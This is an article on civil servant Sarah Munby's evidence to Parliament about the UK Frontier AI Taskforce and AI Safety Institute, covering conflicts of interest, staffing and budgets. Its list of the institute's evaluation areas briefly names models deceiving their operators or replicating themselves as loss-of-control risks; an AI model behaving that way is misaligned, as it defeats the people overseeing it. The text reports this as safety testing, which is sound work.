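# Sarah Munby's evidence to Parliament on the Frontier AI Taskforce and the UK AI Safety Institute

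## The taskforce, the institute and Munby's duty to answer for them

Sarah Munby is a British civil servant who was permanent secretary of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) from its creation in February 2023 until July 2025. She had joined the civil service from the consultancy McKinsey in 2019 and had been permanent secretary of the business department since July 2020. At DSIT she answered to Parliament for the Frontier AI Taskforce, a unit that came to specialise in the risks of the most capable AI models, and for the AI Safety Institute, which the taskforce became in November 2023. She did so in letters and hearings, usually with a minister beside her.

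### Permanent secretary and accounting officer

A permanent secretary is the most senior civil servant in a UK government department and serves ministers of any party. At DSIT, Munby worked for the Conservative Michelle Donelan, for Chloe Smith, who covered Donelan's maternity leave, and then for Labour's Peter Kyle. The minister decides policy. In an interview with Civil Service World (2023), a magazine for officials, Munby said that decisions in the civil service go up to secretaries of state, and called that "completely correct".

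Responsibility for spending works differently, because each department has an accounting officer, normally the permanent secretary, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department uses public money. Other officials speak on their minister's behalf when they appear before a select committee (a cross-party group of MPs or peers that questions ministers and officials and publishes reports), but an accounting officer has to defend the spending as her own responsibility. If she thinks a minister's plan is improper or poor value, she can ask for a written instruction before going ahead, and the minister then takes responsibility for the decision.

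A small example of this split in responsibility arose in Munby's department in March 2024. Donelan had written publicly to UKRI, the main public funder of research, with concerns about members of one of its advisory panels, and the department paid £15,000 to settle the libel claim that followed. In *Michelle Donelan's Statement to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee*, Donelan (2024) apologised for not having sent the letter in confidence and told peers that the department's accounting officer had approved the legal spending. Donelan therefore had to answer for the letter, while Munby, as accounting officer, had to answer for the payment.

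Committees therefore have a reason to want to hear from both people, and the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) hearing of 13 December 2023 roughly followed that pattern. Greg Clark, who chaired the committee, asked whether an AI Bill was coming, and Donelan replied. Graham Stringer asked how many people in the department worked on AI, and Donelan passed the question to Munby. On conflicts of interest (private interests that could influence, or seem to influence, how someone carries out a public duty), Donelan argued that real experts in AI would always have some, and Munby then explained the procedure for dealing with them.

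The division was not strict. Munby also told the committee, for instance, that most regulators already had the basic legal powers they needed for AI. That was the government's position, and it carries no more independent weight than if Donelan had stated it. Munby's replies on staff, money and procedure carry more weight because she was describing things she ran.

### The taskforce

In the UK government's announcement of 24 April 2023, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, Donelan and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised £100 million in start-up funding for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, are general-purpose AI systems trained on very large amounts of data.

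The plan included safety, but most of the announcement was about adoption. The taskforce was to build "sovereign" national capability, spend its money on infrastructure for foundation models and on procurement for public services, and start its first public-service pilots within six months. The £100 million was in addition to about £900 million the government had already set aside for computing power.

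Ministers said they had modelled the unit on the Vaccine Taskforce, which secured Britain's covid vaccines in 2020. That taskforce had sat in the business department, where Munby became permanent secretary in July 2020. Its chair, the venture capitalist Kate Bingham, reported to the prime minister. Similarly, the AI taskforce would have an expert chair and report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

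The chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. Ministers named him on 18 June in the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, but he had held the post since 14 June, according to a later UK government declaration of his interests. He was unpaid, as Munby confirmed when Clark raised the point in December. He also held stakes in AI companies, and Munby was responsible for agreeing with him how to handle them.

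The June announcement said the taskforce would have the same "delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce, so that Hogarth and his team could "make decisions at pace". This authority matters for what Munby later had to answer. Ministers and senior officials normally hold a department's authority to hire people and commit money, and they pass parts of it down. A unit with delegated authority can act within set limits without seeking approval each time. The UK government did not publish the taskforce's limits, including how much money it could commit on its own and which decisions ministers kept for themselves.

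However, delegation did not transfer the accounting officer's duty. In a written statement to the Commons on 19 September (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023), the government said that a team of civil servants would work alongside the taskforce's researchers. A senior DSIT official oversaw that team and reported to the permanent secretary "as Accounting Officer".

The small unit therefore had two reporting lines. Hogarth answered to Sunak and the technology secretary, while the civil servants around him answered, through that senior official, to Munby. This arrangement could appeal to a government in a hurry, but it also meant that an outsider with the prime minister's backing could press for speed while Munby remained answerable for the spending and for the propriety of his appointment. In her interview that summer, she said that she wanted DSIT to have "a higher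 risk appetite", which suggests she was unlikely to slow the project, although the taskforce did not come up.

Over the summer the taskforce's emphasis moved from adoption towards safety. By June its main job for the coming months was safety research ahead of an international summit that Britain would host in the autumn, and AI companies had promised it early or priority access to their models. On 7 September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the government said the new name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating their risks.

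The September statement also introduced an advisory board, whose members included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Alongside the new aims, the government kept the taskforce's earlier ones, which were to strengthen British AI capability and to find uses for AI in public services.

### The institute

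Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023. It came into being on 2 November, the second day of the summit at Bletchley Park. That day, in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) told Baroness Stowell, chair of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, that the taskforce was moving into "a more permanent structure". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the plan in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023).

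Hogarth remained chair, the advisory board stayed on, and the taskforce's researchers became the core of the new staff. The institute took over only the safety research and the evaluations. The work on public-sector uses of AI and on national capability remained elsewhere in DSIT as ordinary policy work. Ministers had promised the original £100 million for all of these purposes together, so anyone tracing the money has to account for this split. The government undertook to fund the institute at the taskforce's 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade, provided that the institute could show it still needed that much.

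The department gave the institute three functions, and evaluation was the most prominent. To evaluate a model is to test it systematically for properties that bear on safety. The early tests were to cover four areas:

- misuse, such as help with cyber attacks or with chemical and biological weapons
- harm to society, including manipulation and biased output
- the strength of a system's safeguards against people trying to break them
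- loss of control, for example a model's ability to deceive its operators or to replicate itself

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued that this was a job for government because most such testing took place inside the companies, where nobody else could verify the results, and because some tests required secret national security knowledge.

The institute's research was meant to make up for the weaknesses of testing. The department accepted that evaluations might miss the limits of what a model can do, and it wanted the institute to improve the methods, build technical tools for regulators and take up safety work that industry had neglected. The institute's remaining function was to help people exchange information. It would set up voluntary channels between companies, governments, academics and the public, and might act as a go-between where competition law or trade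 secrets kept firms from talking to one another. When Donelan listed the three functions to the Commons committee in December, she described this one more narrowly, as support for other countries.

The institute had no powers of compulsion. It was not a regulator and would not determine government regulation, which the government had left to existing sector regulators. It would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for decisions to release a model. Even its access to models depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. Companies had pledged access to the taskforce, and the department said only that it would seek the same for the institute.

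The institute was part of DSIT, but its formal status was harder to establish than its functions. The launch paper called it a "state-backed organisation" and "a new institution established for the long-term", phrases that would suit an independent public body. On 13 December, Donelan told the Commons committee, "It is a part of the Department"; Munby, sitting next to her, did not add to the answer. Munby (2023) had already written in October that the taskforce followed the same conflict-of-interest procedures as the rest of DSIT. In June 2025, Civil Service World's *Spending Review* coverage still described the institute as a DSIT directorate, meaning an internal division.

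UKRI is a separate public body, and when the Public Accounts Committee (2025) examined its grants on 5 June 2025, its chief executive and finance chief gave evidence alongside Munby. The institute's accounting officer, by contrast, was the department's own, Munby. She still held that position when Peter Kyle (2025) renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. She had been gone for a year when Andy Burnham's new government decided to disband DSIT, a decision that Computer Weekly reported.

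### Munby's evidence to committees

The Lords were the first to question Munby about the taskforce. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Letter from the Chair to Sarah Munby* (2023), dated 22 September, Baroness Stowell asked her how DSIT was handling Hogarth's conflicts of interest. Munby replied four weeks later. Emran Mian, then a director general at DSIT and later Munby's successor, also spoke for the department on the subject. He was its witness on 8 November, six days after the institute's launch, when MPs held another hearing on AI, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023).

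The hearing of 13 December 2023 produced two transcripts because Clark took AI first and the department's general work afterwards. Munby said nothing about the taskforce or the institute in the second transcript, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2023).

She appeared with Donelan once more in March 2024, for the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024) session. After the change of government, she appeared with Kyle for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). Her two hearings in 2025 were before the Public Accounts Committee, the Commons committee that examines government spending and regularly calls accounting officers. The January hearing was part of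 UK Parliament's *Use of AI in Government* (2024) inquiry.

UK Parliament's web page *Sarah Munby* lists only three transcripts, two from December 2023 and one from June 2025.

| Date | Committee | Form | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2023 | Communications and Digital Committee (Lords) | Letter from Munby | Hogarth's conflicts of interest |
| 13 December 2023 | Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (Commons) | Hearing, with Donelan | Governance of AI, including AI staff and conflicts of interest |
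| 13 December 2023 | Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (Commons) | Same hearing, separate transcript | General work of DSIT |
| 12 March 2024 | House of Lords Science and Technology Committee | Hearing, with Donelan | Work of the secretary of state |
| 3 December 2024 | Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (Commons) | Hearing, with Kyle | General work of DSIT |
| 30 January 2025 | Public Accounts Committee (Commons) | Hearing | Use of AI in government |
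| 5 June 2025 | Public Accounts Committee (Commons) | Hearing, with UKRI's chief executive | UKRI's research grants |

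## Ian Hogarth's investments and how Munby handled them

Ian Hogarth had invested his own money in the industry that the taskforce was going to examine. DSIT's register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, lists four of his shareholdings as falling directly within the taskforce's work. They were in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Stability AI, best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion; Conjecture, a London start-up that works on AI safety; and Lakera, which sells security tools for language models. He also remained a general partner at Plural, his venture capital fund, while he was chair.

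The taskforce could affect the value of all four companies. A developer whose model did well in a government test might find it easier to raise money, and a government that wanted more safety testing would probably create business for the companies selling it. Hogarth would also receive confidential information about their competitors. These conflicts can arise without bad faith, so departments have rules for them even when nobody suspects the person concerned.

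In such cases, officials agree on steps they call mitigations. The appointee can sell the shares (divestment), stay out of decisions that affect them (recusal), or promise not to share official information with business contacts. When ministers named Hogarth in June 2023, the UK government told journalists that he would sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models or safety tools for them. It did not name the companies or give a deadline for the sales.

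### Munby's letter to the Lords

Hogarth was among the first witnesses when the Lords Communications and Digital Committee began its hearings on large language models on 12 September 2023. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) also lists Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, as a witness, so Hogarth gave evidence alongside an employee of a company in which Hogarth held shares. Members raised Hogarth's conflicts of interest with him at the hearing, and Baroness Stowell wrote to Munby ten days later.

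Munby (2023) replied on 19 October that she had carried out "a full review" of Hogarth's potential conflicts and had agreed measures with him. They had both signed a joint statement of those measures. She declined to publish the statement because it was commercially sensitive, and gave the committee a summary of the approach instead.

The summary mostly described procedure. Because the taskforce followed normal DSIT rules, Hogarth would come under the standard business appointment rules, which govern the jobs people take after leaving government. Munby and Hogarth had reviewed his direct and indirect holdings in detail, and the mitigation for each depended on the nature of the business and of his stake. DSIT would keep checking as the taskforce's work changed. Munby ended by offering to meet.

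Stowell learned from Munby's letter who had done the review and how, but very little about its outcome. Munby named no company and did not mention divestment, so the June press notice was more informative about what Hogarth would have to do. Her sentences on "actual, potential or perceived" interests and on regular checks repeated that notice almost word for word. She was also unclear about progress, writing that she had "put in place measures" and, a few lines later, that she and Hogarth "are putting in place" mitigations for each holding. Her evidence to MPs in December, when some sales were still to come, suggests that the work was unfinished in October.

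The committee accepted the offer of a meeting and saw Munby in private before it finished its report in January 2024. It did not publish the date or an account of what she told members. Stowell wrote to her again on 30 November. The committee later cited that letter to support its view that more openness at the start would settle many questions about the integrity of AI policy and let appointees answer questions about their finances with confidence. The October letter is the only one from Munby in UK Parliament's *Large language models*, the list of the inquiry's publications.

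### Munby's answers of 13 December 2023

MPs got more detail at the hearing recorded in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), where the Labour MP Rebecca Long Bailey asked what mitigations applied to Hogarth and to anyone else at the institute with a conflict of interest. Donelan replied briefly, and then Munby described the method.

DSIT first defined the scope of the taskforce. Munby then sat down with Hogarth and compared "every single line of his portfolio" with that definition. Hogarth agreed to divest every holding related to the scope at its value on the date of his appointment. DSIT adapted this approach for other recruits, partly so that it could bring them in quickly.

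The definition of scope matters a great deal, because a holding outside it needed no mitigation. The taskforce's turn towards safety also made that scope likely to change. Munby did not tell the MPs how she had defined it, and none of them asked.

Suppose a chair owns 1,000 shares in an AI company, worth £100 each on the day he takes office. Six months later, the company does well in a government test and the shares reach £150. If he sold at that price, he would receive £150,000, and the extra £50,000 might be due to his own unit's work. Under Munby's rule, he receives the £100,000 the shares were worth when he took office, and the buyer gets the benefit of the rise. Because his unit's work can't change what he is paid, he has no financial reason to favour the company.

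This also explains Munby's remark that the arrangement came at "a significant personal cost to Ian", because he was giving up any gain in the value of his holdings since June.

The rule is harder to apply when shares fall. If the price in the same example were £60, a payment of £100,000 would be £40,000 above the shares' market value, and a buyer would have to be willing to pay it. Munby did not cover that case or tell the committee who the buyers would be. Their identity matters because the buyer gains from any rise after the price is fixed, so the safeguard works only if the seller has no stake in the buyer.

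Munby assured the committee that Hogarth had been unable to gain any financial advantage from his work for the taskforce. Her assurance was partly a promise, because she also told MPs that the divestments "will take place" at the June value.

Long Bailey then asked whether the department would publish a declaration of outside interests for the institute's leaders. Munby replied that it would not usually go beyond the normal arrangements for civil servants and public appointments. Long Bailey took this to mean that there would be no documentary evidence of the divestments. Munby said that DSIT might provide further details once the divestments were complete, but that it would not give a running commentary on individual shareholdings because in some cases that would be "market moving".

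Long Bailey concluded that MPs would just have to take Munby's word for it. Munby replied, "That is ultimately how the conflicts of interest process in Government usually works."

Munby's market argument is a good reason to keep quiet about a sale under negotiation. Shares in a private company have no daily public price, but investors negotiate over them, and a buyer who knows that a large shareholder is obliged to sell can offer less. Other investors may start to wonder about the company too. The argument is a much weaker reason to withhold everything else, because DSIT could have described the kinds of mitigation it was using, or set a date for finishing them, without naming any company. The argument also no longer applies once a sale is complete, which Munby more or less conceded by leaving open the possibility of publishing details later.

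Hogarth's agreement with DSIT took effect on 14 June, one day less than six months before the hearing. At least some of the divestments were still unfinished at the time of the hearing. Nobody asked Munby how many remained or when they would be done.

### The Lords report and the government's response

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee discussed conflicts of interest in *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024. It raised them as part of its concern about regulatory capture, the risk that officials who lack technical knowledge will rely on a narrow group of industry experts and end up with rules that suit particular companies. The committee wanted the government to bring in more outside expertise. It accepted that many of these experts would have large financial conflicts, and gave Hogarth's position as an example.

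Members commended Hogarth's commitment to public service and acknowledged that it had cost him money. They were "reassured by the seriousness with which Government treats these issues" and said there was no suggestion of a link between his investments, his appointment and the later changes in government policy. This mattered because the committee argued elsewhere in the report that the government had moved too far towards a narrow, high-stakes view of AI safety, and Hogarth had become chair just as that change was beginning.

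The committee was reassured that officials took the problem seriously, but this did not amount to approval of what they did about it. The committee did not write that its members had seen the joint statement. It objected that DSIT had set no deadline for publicly confirming that the mitigations were complete, and that the public had too little information about the kinds of mitigation involved.

For high-profile AI roles, the committee therefore recommended that the government publish high-level information about the types of mitigation, then confirm publicly within six months of appointment that the mitigations were complete. For Hogarth, that confirmation would have been due by mid-December 2023, the same week that Munby told MPs about divestments still to come. DSIT would have missed this deadline, but the committee had not yet proposed it.

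The committee had looked at Munby's process for handling conflicts of interest and asked for more openness about its results. The government's response, which Donelan (2024) sent to Stowell on 17 April, dealt with conflicts in one short paragraph. She wrote that everyone joining the institute's research unit had to declare their conflicts, and that the institute mitigated them in line with the process "agreed by the DSIT Permanent Secretary". She neither accepted nor rejected the idea of a statement within six months, and she did not mention the chair.

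On 2 May Stowell (2024) replied that she was disappointed. She argued that safeguards against regulatory capture had to "go beyond declaring interests", since even an unfounded perception of closeness between technology leaders and AI policy could do lasting damage to public trust. She asked for stronger governance of AI standards and policy decisions generally, and did not mention the six-month statement again. Responding to her letter in Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must 'go beyond' current approach to LLMs*, a DSIT spokesperson defended the department's record on copyright, regulation and research funding but did not mention conflicts of interest.

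### The register of October 2024

DSIT (2024) opened a collection of registers of interests on 14 October 2024 and added Hogarth's entry four days later, sixteen months after his appointment and ten months after Munby had told MPs not to expect anything out of the ordinary. Krupa and Hersey (2024) reported the entry the same day in *Appointment of UK AI safety institute's chief due to end in December*, but focused on the end date of his term.

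The entry, which DSIT updated in February 2025 after Hogarth's reappointment, confirms most of what Munby had told the committees. Hogarth had sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He had also sold a stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although DSIT had judged it out of scope. The department also confirmed the pricing rule Munby had described, under which it valued the assets as at June 2023 so that Hogarth would not benefit from anything that happened afterwards.

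Stability AI is the exception. Munby had told MPs that Hogarth had agreed to divest all holdings related to the taskforce's scope, and DSIT placed Stability AI within that scope. But DSIT did not record a sale. It wrote that he had "made arrangements" so that he would not personally profit from his shareholding, without explaining what the arrangements were or why he had not sold.

This probably has much the same financial effect as divestment, because a shareholder who cannot profit has little reason to help the company. Unlike divestment, though, it might leave Hogarth with a shareholder's votes or access to information, and an undertaking about gains leaves open what happens to losses. Munby's description in December 2023 may well have been accurate about what he had agreed to do. It matched what had happened by the time DSIT published for three of the four companies.

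The department also disclosed rules that Munby had not described in her letter or at the hearing. Hogarth had to recuse himself from procurement decisions involving companies in which he held financial interests, and he could not share non-public information from his role with outside interests. He agreed to stay out of Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. He also could not have any direct economic interest in those companies, except as a passive minority investor in a collective fund. Munby's letter had mentioned indirect holdings, but her answers to MPs were about the shares he owned himself and did not disclose that his work at Plural was continuing under separate restrictions.

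Some of her account still cannot be checked. DSIT did not publish the dates of the sales, the prices or the buyers. It also did not name the Plural companies in scope or give a full list of the investments it had cleared as irrelevant. Outsiders still have to rely on her judgement about which investments were relevant, much as Long Bailey had complained.

Stowell wrote to Munby again on 29 October, eleven days after the entry appeared. The inquiry's list of publications doesn't include a reply. Three weeks later, opening the Lords debate on her committee's report, Stowell welcomed the publication of conflicts of interest for "key senior figures" at DSIT and called it a really good example to everyone else, according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). By then the public had the kind of information the committee had asked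 for, about ten months later than it had recommended.

### The dispute over Matt Clifford in 2026

More than a year after Munby left, MPs had a similar argument about Matt Clifford, the chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research with public money. Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that he planned to take a job at Anthropic. McDonald (2026), the science minister, later told MPs that the interim permanent secretary had agreed mitigations in August, including recusal from decisions that could benefit Anthropic and limits on the use of ARIA's information. Clifford's job became public on 2 September. Two days later, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the combination of roles "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), and asked whether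 the government would ever judge a conflict too significant for recusal. Clifford decided to resign on 6 September but agreed to stay until 6 November. In the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Liam Byrne asked ministers to publish the assessments behind the original decision. McDonald replied to Onwurah, listing the mitigations for the handover period and promising to review how his department manages conflicts. ARIA held a commercial licence with Anthropic, but nobody had alleged that Clifford did anything improper, as The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* pointed out. Hogarth had been able to end his financial interest in Anthropic by selling his shares at a fixed price. Clifford was going to work for the company, so unless he gave up one of the two jobs, the department could rely only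 on recusal and confidentiality.

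## Staff and outside recruits: the hearing of December 2023

MPs asked 67 questions about AI on 13 December 2023, only five of which concerned Hogarth and conflicts of interest. They also asked how many people in the department worked on AI, how much the rest of its staff understood about it, and whether anyone was checking that regulators had the powers they would need. Munby answered most of the questions about staff.

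### The headcount

Graham Stringer asked how many people at DSIT were working on AI. Munby said around 120 worked in teams that did nothing else, according to the transcript of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. She said other teams, such as the one responsible for online safety, also spent a lot of time on AI, but she could not give a number for them.

Stringer then asked what percentage of the department's resources went to AI, "even if it is not in terms of personnel". Munby said this was hard to define and went back to headcount. She said DSIT had a little over 2,000 people, so the answer was between 5% and 10%.

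Dividing 120 by 2,000 gives 6%, the figure the Conservative MP Stephen Metcalfe used a few minutes later. To reach 10%, the top of Munby's range, the department would have needed about 200 people working on AI. Her upper figure makes sense only if she included some of the time of teams like online safety.

The size of the whole department is also uncertain. The Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023) put DSIT at roughly 1,500 civil servants in September 2023, which would make 120 people 8% of the department. The department may have grown in the autumn, or the two counts may have included different people.

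Munby's figure of 120 covered every dedicated AI team, presumably including officials who worked on regulation as well as the institute's researchers. Nobody asked her how many belonged to the institute. Rebecca Long Bailey came closest when she asked when it would have a management team in place, and Donelan named Hogarth and two members of the advisory board in reply. Neither witness mentioned Ollie Ilott, a former Downing Street official whom the taskforce had brought in as director by September.

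Stringer had asked about resources but got no answer about money. Headcount is also a poor guide to spending in a department like DSIT, which passes much of its budget on to other bodies. The AI programmes Donelan described that morning included a £900 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, and such a project can cost a great deal while employing few officials.

### General training and outside specialists

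Metcalfe asked what the department was doing to train the 94% of its staff who did not work directly on AI. Munby told him that every civil servant was due to get seven hours of data-related training that year, under a scheme called One Big Thing. DSIT also offered apprenticeships, some at postgraduate level. But she wanted "a balance, where everybody is sheep-dipped", meaning given the same basic course, and the department also has people from outside who are close to the cutting edge.

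Staff and outside recruits would do different jobs. An official with some general training can commission a test of an AI model and work out what the result means for policy. Designing a test of whether the model could help someone carry out a cyber attack takes a specialist. A few hours' training on data won't produce one, and Munby, who called the training a foundation, did not claim that it would.

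Most people with that expertise worked for AI companies or had close links to them. Donelan told the committee that, by some accounts, the people who truly understood the most capable models would fit into one train carriage. With so few candidates, the department could hardly avoid conflicts of interest, and each might take time to resolve.

Munby's solution was a conflicts team dedicated to the taskforce. It applied a version of the process she had used for Hogarth, adjusted for how much influence each recruit had over policy. She wanted the conversations about conflicts to be systematic and "pacy", so that the department could "bring people on quickly".

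A dedicated team could plausibly save time. It would already know which companies fell within the taskforce's scope and would see the same kinds of holdings repeatedly, whereas a general personnel office might have to start from scratch with each researcher. MPs did not ask, and Munby did not say, how large the team was, how long its checks took or whether it had ever turned anyone away. The taskforce recruited quickly, but without those details it is hard to know how much the conflicts team contributed.

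Some of the recruits also had ties they could not end by selling shares. Yarin Gal, the taskforce's research director, kept his post as an associate professor at Oxford. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang came on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit they had co-founded and one of the taskforce's partner organisations. When Munby described the process, she spoke mostly about investments and did not explain how it dealt with jobs that recruits kept elsewhere.

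Clark said that he knew some of the recruits and that the department had "an impressive record" in attracting excellent people from the private sector. He was more worried about staff numbers, because the largest AI companies had many times more people working to influence DSIT than it had to respond to them. Donelan replied that the department had also recruited from civil society and smaller businesses, and that it consulted widely.

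### How the taskforce counted its researchers

Since September, the taskforce had been publishing its specialists' combined years of experience in frontier AI rather than the number of researchers. When Hogarth arrived in June, the department had one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join and had three years' experience. Eleven weeks later, the taskforce reported a total of more than 50 years. Its new researchers had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft, and research organisations including Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety.

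The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its second progress report on 30 October, six weeks before Munby's hearing. The team's combined research experience had risen to 150 years, and Hogarth wrote that the team had "tripled" its capacity. Jade Leung had joined from OpenAI, where she led work on the governance of advanced AI, and Rumman Chowdhury had come from Humane Intelligence, which she had co-founded. The taskforce still did not give the number of researchers.

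Hogarth's third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024), finally gave a figure in February. The institute had taken on 23 technical researchers, with 168 years of experience between them, and aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By May it had more than 30, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

| Date | Combined years of experience | Technical researchers |
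|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| September 2023 | more than 50 | not given |
| October 2023 | 150 | not given |
| February 2024 | 168 | 23 |
| May 2024 | not given | more than 30 |

The February figures average about seven years per researcher. If the October average was similar, 150 years would mean about 20 people. This rough estimate suggests that researchers made up perhaps a sixth of the 120 people Munby counted in December. Outside organisations also did some of the technical work. The taskforce had 11 partners by October, including RAND and Apollo Research, and a count of DSIT's own staff would presumably have excluded the partners' employees.

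Counting years of experience has one advantage over a plain headcount, in which a new graduate and the former head of a company's safety team count the same. The taskforce badly needed people like the latter.

Total years of experience is an imperfect measure of capacity. Ten people with five years' experience each have the same total as five people with ten, but the ten can probably run more tests. The total also grows without recruitment, because 20 researchers together gain 20 years of experience every year. It rose by 18 years between November and January, and the passage of time could account for about five of those.

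The total also doesn't show departures. David Krueger, who had helped set up the research programme, went back to academia during the winter, and Chowdhury stepped back about three months after the taskforce announced her. The taskforce did not explain what qualified as frontier experience, or whether someone like Gal, who kept another job, counted in full. Even so, Hogarth called the total the institute's "core KPI", or main performance indicator.

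### Pay

Hogarth wrote in October that persuading leading researchers to join the government was the hardest part of building the taskforce, because pay in the field had "ballooned" and the companies also offered prestige and the chance to learn. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce report. He did not say what the taskforce was paying.

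Munby did not say either. No MP asked her about the specialists' pay in the AI session, and the subject did not come up in the second session. The closest question there came again from Long Bailey, who had noticed that administration costs fell by 12.5% in the main estimates for 2023–24, the department's annual request to Parliament for money, with cuts of 20% in some core areas such as staff costs. She asked how this would affect the running of the department.

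Munby replied that she would need to see which numbers Long Bailey was comparing, but that the changes were probably technical adjustments. According to the second transcript from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, she said a 20% cut in administrative positions was "certainly not, in any sense, happening on the ground". As with Stringer's question, she answered a question about money by talking about people. She ruled out large job cuts but did not tell the committee what DSIT spent on staff, let alone on AI researchers.

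### The review of regulators' powers

The government was leaving AI regulation to existing regulators, so in August 2023 the committee called for a gap analysis to check whether each regulator had the legal powers it would need. When Clark asked in December whether the government would publish the analysis, Donelan said the government had not done it "as formally" as he was suggesting.

Munby nevertheless defended the approach as systematic, because officials were asking every regulator about its expertise and powers. She argued that it was also continuous, because regulators changed their minds. Some had thought they needed new powers but decided otherwise as they learned more about AI.

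Clark thought the pandemic had shown the value of preparing systematically for unpredictable threats. He asked whether the department could share the analysis and keep it updated. Munby said only that it might be appropriate to share more at some point. Clark had already allowed for updates, so the continuous nature of the work was a weak reason to keep it private.

She was equally unforthcoming in the second session about DSIT's outcome delivery plan, which set out how the department would measure its performance. She told MPs that departments across government were keeping these plans internal that year, but that a public update would cover most of the contents.

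In February 2024 the government moved closer to Clark's position and promised to work with departments and regulators to review potential gaps. Clark welcomed this in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step*.

### The committee's report of May 2024

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its final report on AI governance on 28 May 2024, shortly before the general election. The committee called the institute's staff "an impressive and growing team" and urged the next government to keep letting the institute recruit the people it needed. It relied on the progress reports for its account of where the recruits came from. The report's chapter on the institute did not return to conflicts of interest or ask for a breakdown of staff.

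Members were much more concerned about access to models. At the Bletchley summit, leading companies had agreed to let governments test their most advanced models before release. But in April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute early access, and Donelan did not confirm in the Commons which models the institute would test. The committee wrote that, if the reports were true, the lack of access would undermine the institute's mission. Munby had not been asked about access in December, and Donelan had been the one to tell MPs about the companies' agreement.

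A week before the committee published, Hogarth wrote in the AI Security Institute's fourth report that the institute had tested a frontier model before release and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. He did not name the model or the companies.

The committee asked the government to list the models the institute had tested before release, summarise the findings, and disclose whether any developer had declined to make changes. It also asked the government to name any company that had refused access and give the company's reasons. On regulators, it called on the next government to publish the gap analysis as soon as practicable. It judged the £10 million that ministers had promised to help regulators deal with AI "clearly insufficient".

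The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the new Labour government's reply on 10 January 2025. Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that ministers promised to give the institute a basis in law but said many details of its work with developers were too commercially sensitive to publish. A summary by the law firm Wiggin, also titled *Governance of AI*, adds that the institute was still working on access agreements for testing. Both summaries report the government's view that existing regulators were best placed to handle AI in their own fields, and neither mentions a promise to publish the gap analysis.

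Commercial sensitivity is a good reason to withhold test results for an unreleased product, but a weaker one for not naming a company that has broken a public promise to allow testing. Ministers kept to the policy after Munby left. When an MP asked in January 2026 whether four named developers had given the institute early access to their latest models, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on testing. But that July he told Parliament that the institute already had early access to recent models from companies including Google DeepMind, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

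## Money and legal status: the hearings of 2024 and 2025

Munby gave evidence three more times between March 2024 and January 2025 but did not mention the institute. Donelan brought it up once in March, Kyle explained his plans for it in December, and nobody raised it at the Public Accounts Committee in January. Munby's answers to questions on other subjects are still relevant to the institute. They covered how a department takes over another's spending, how the government controls what it spends on AI, and how far ministers can direct an independent public body.

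### The institute's budget

Three figures can describe what a government spends on a project. Ministers announce a sum, which may cover several years or purposes. Parliament then approves a budget for each financial year, which starts in April, through the estimates, and can revise it later in the year through supplementary estimates. The department's annual accounts record what it spent. The £100 million of April 2023 was an announced sum, and ministers never meant it for safety work alone.

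When Donelan and Munby appeared before the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 12 March 2024, Donelan explained that DSIT had held money back in case Britain rejoined Horizon, the EU's research programme. Britain did not secure a deal within the financial year, so the money went back to the Treasury. Donelan said this was standard practice for unspent funds. The institute therefore could not assume that it would keep any money the taskforce left unspent in 2023–24.

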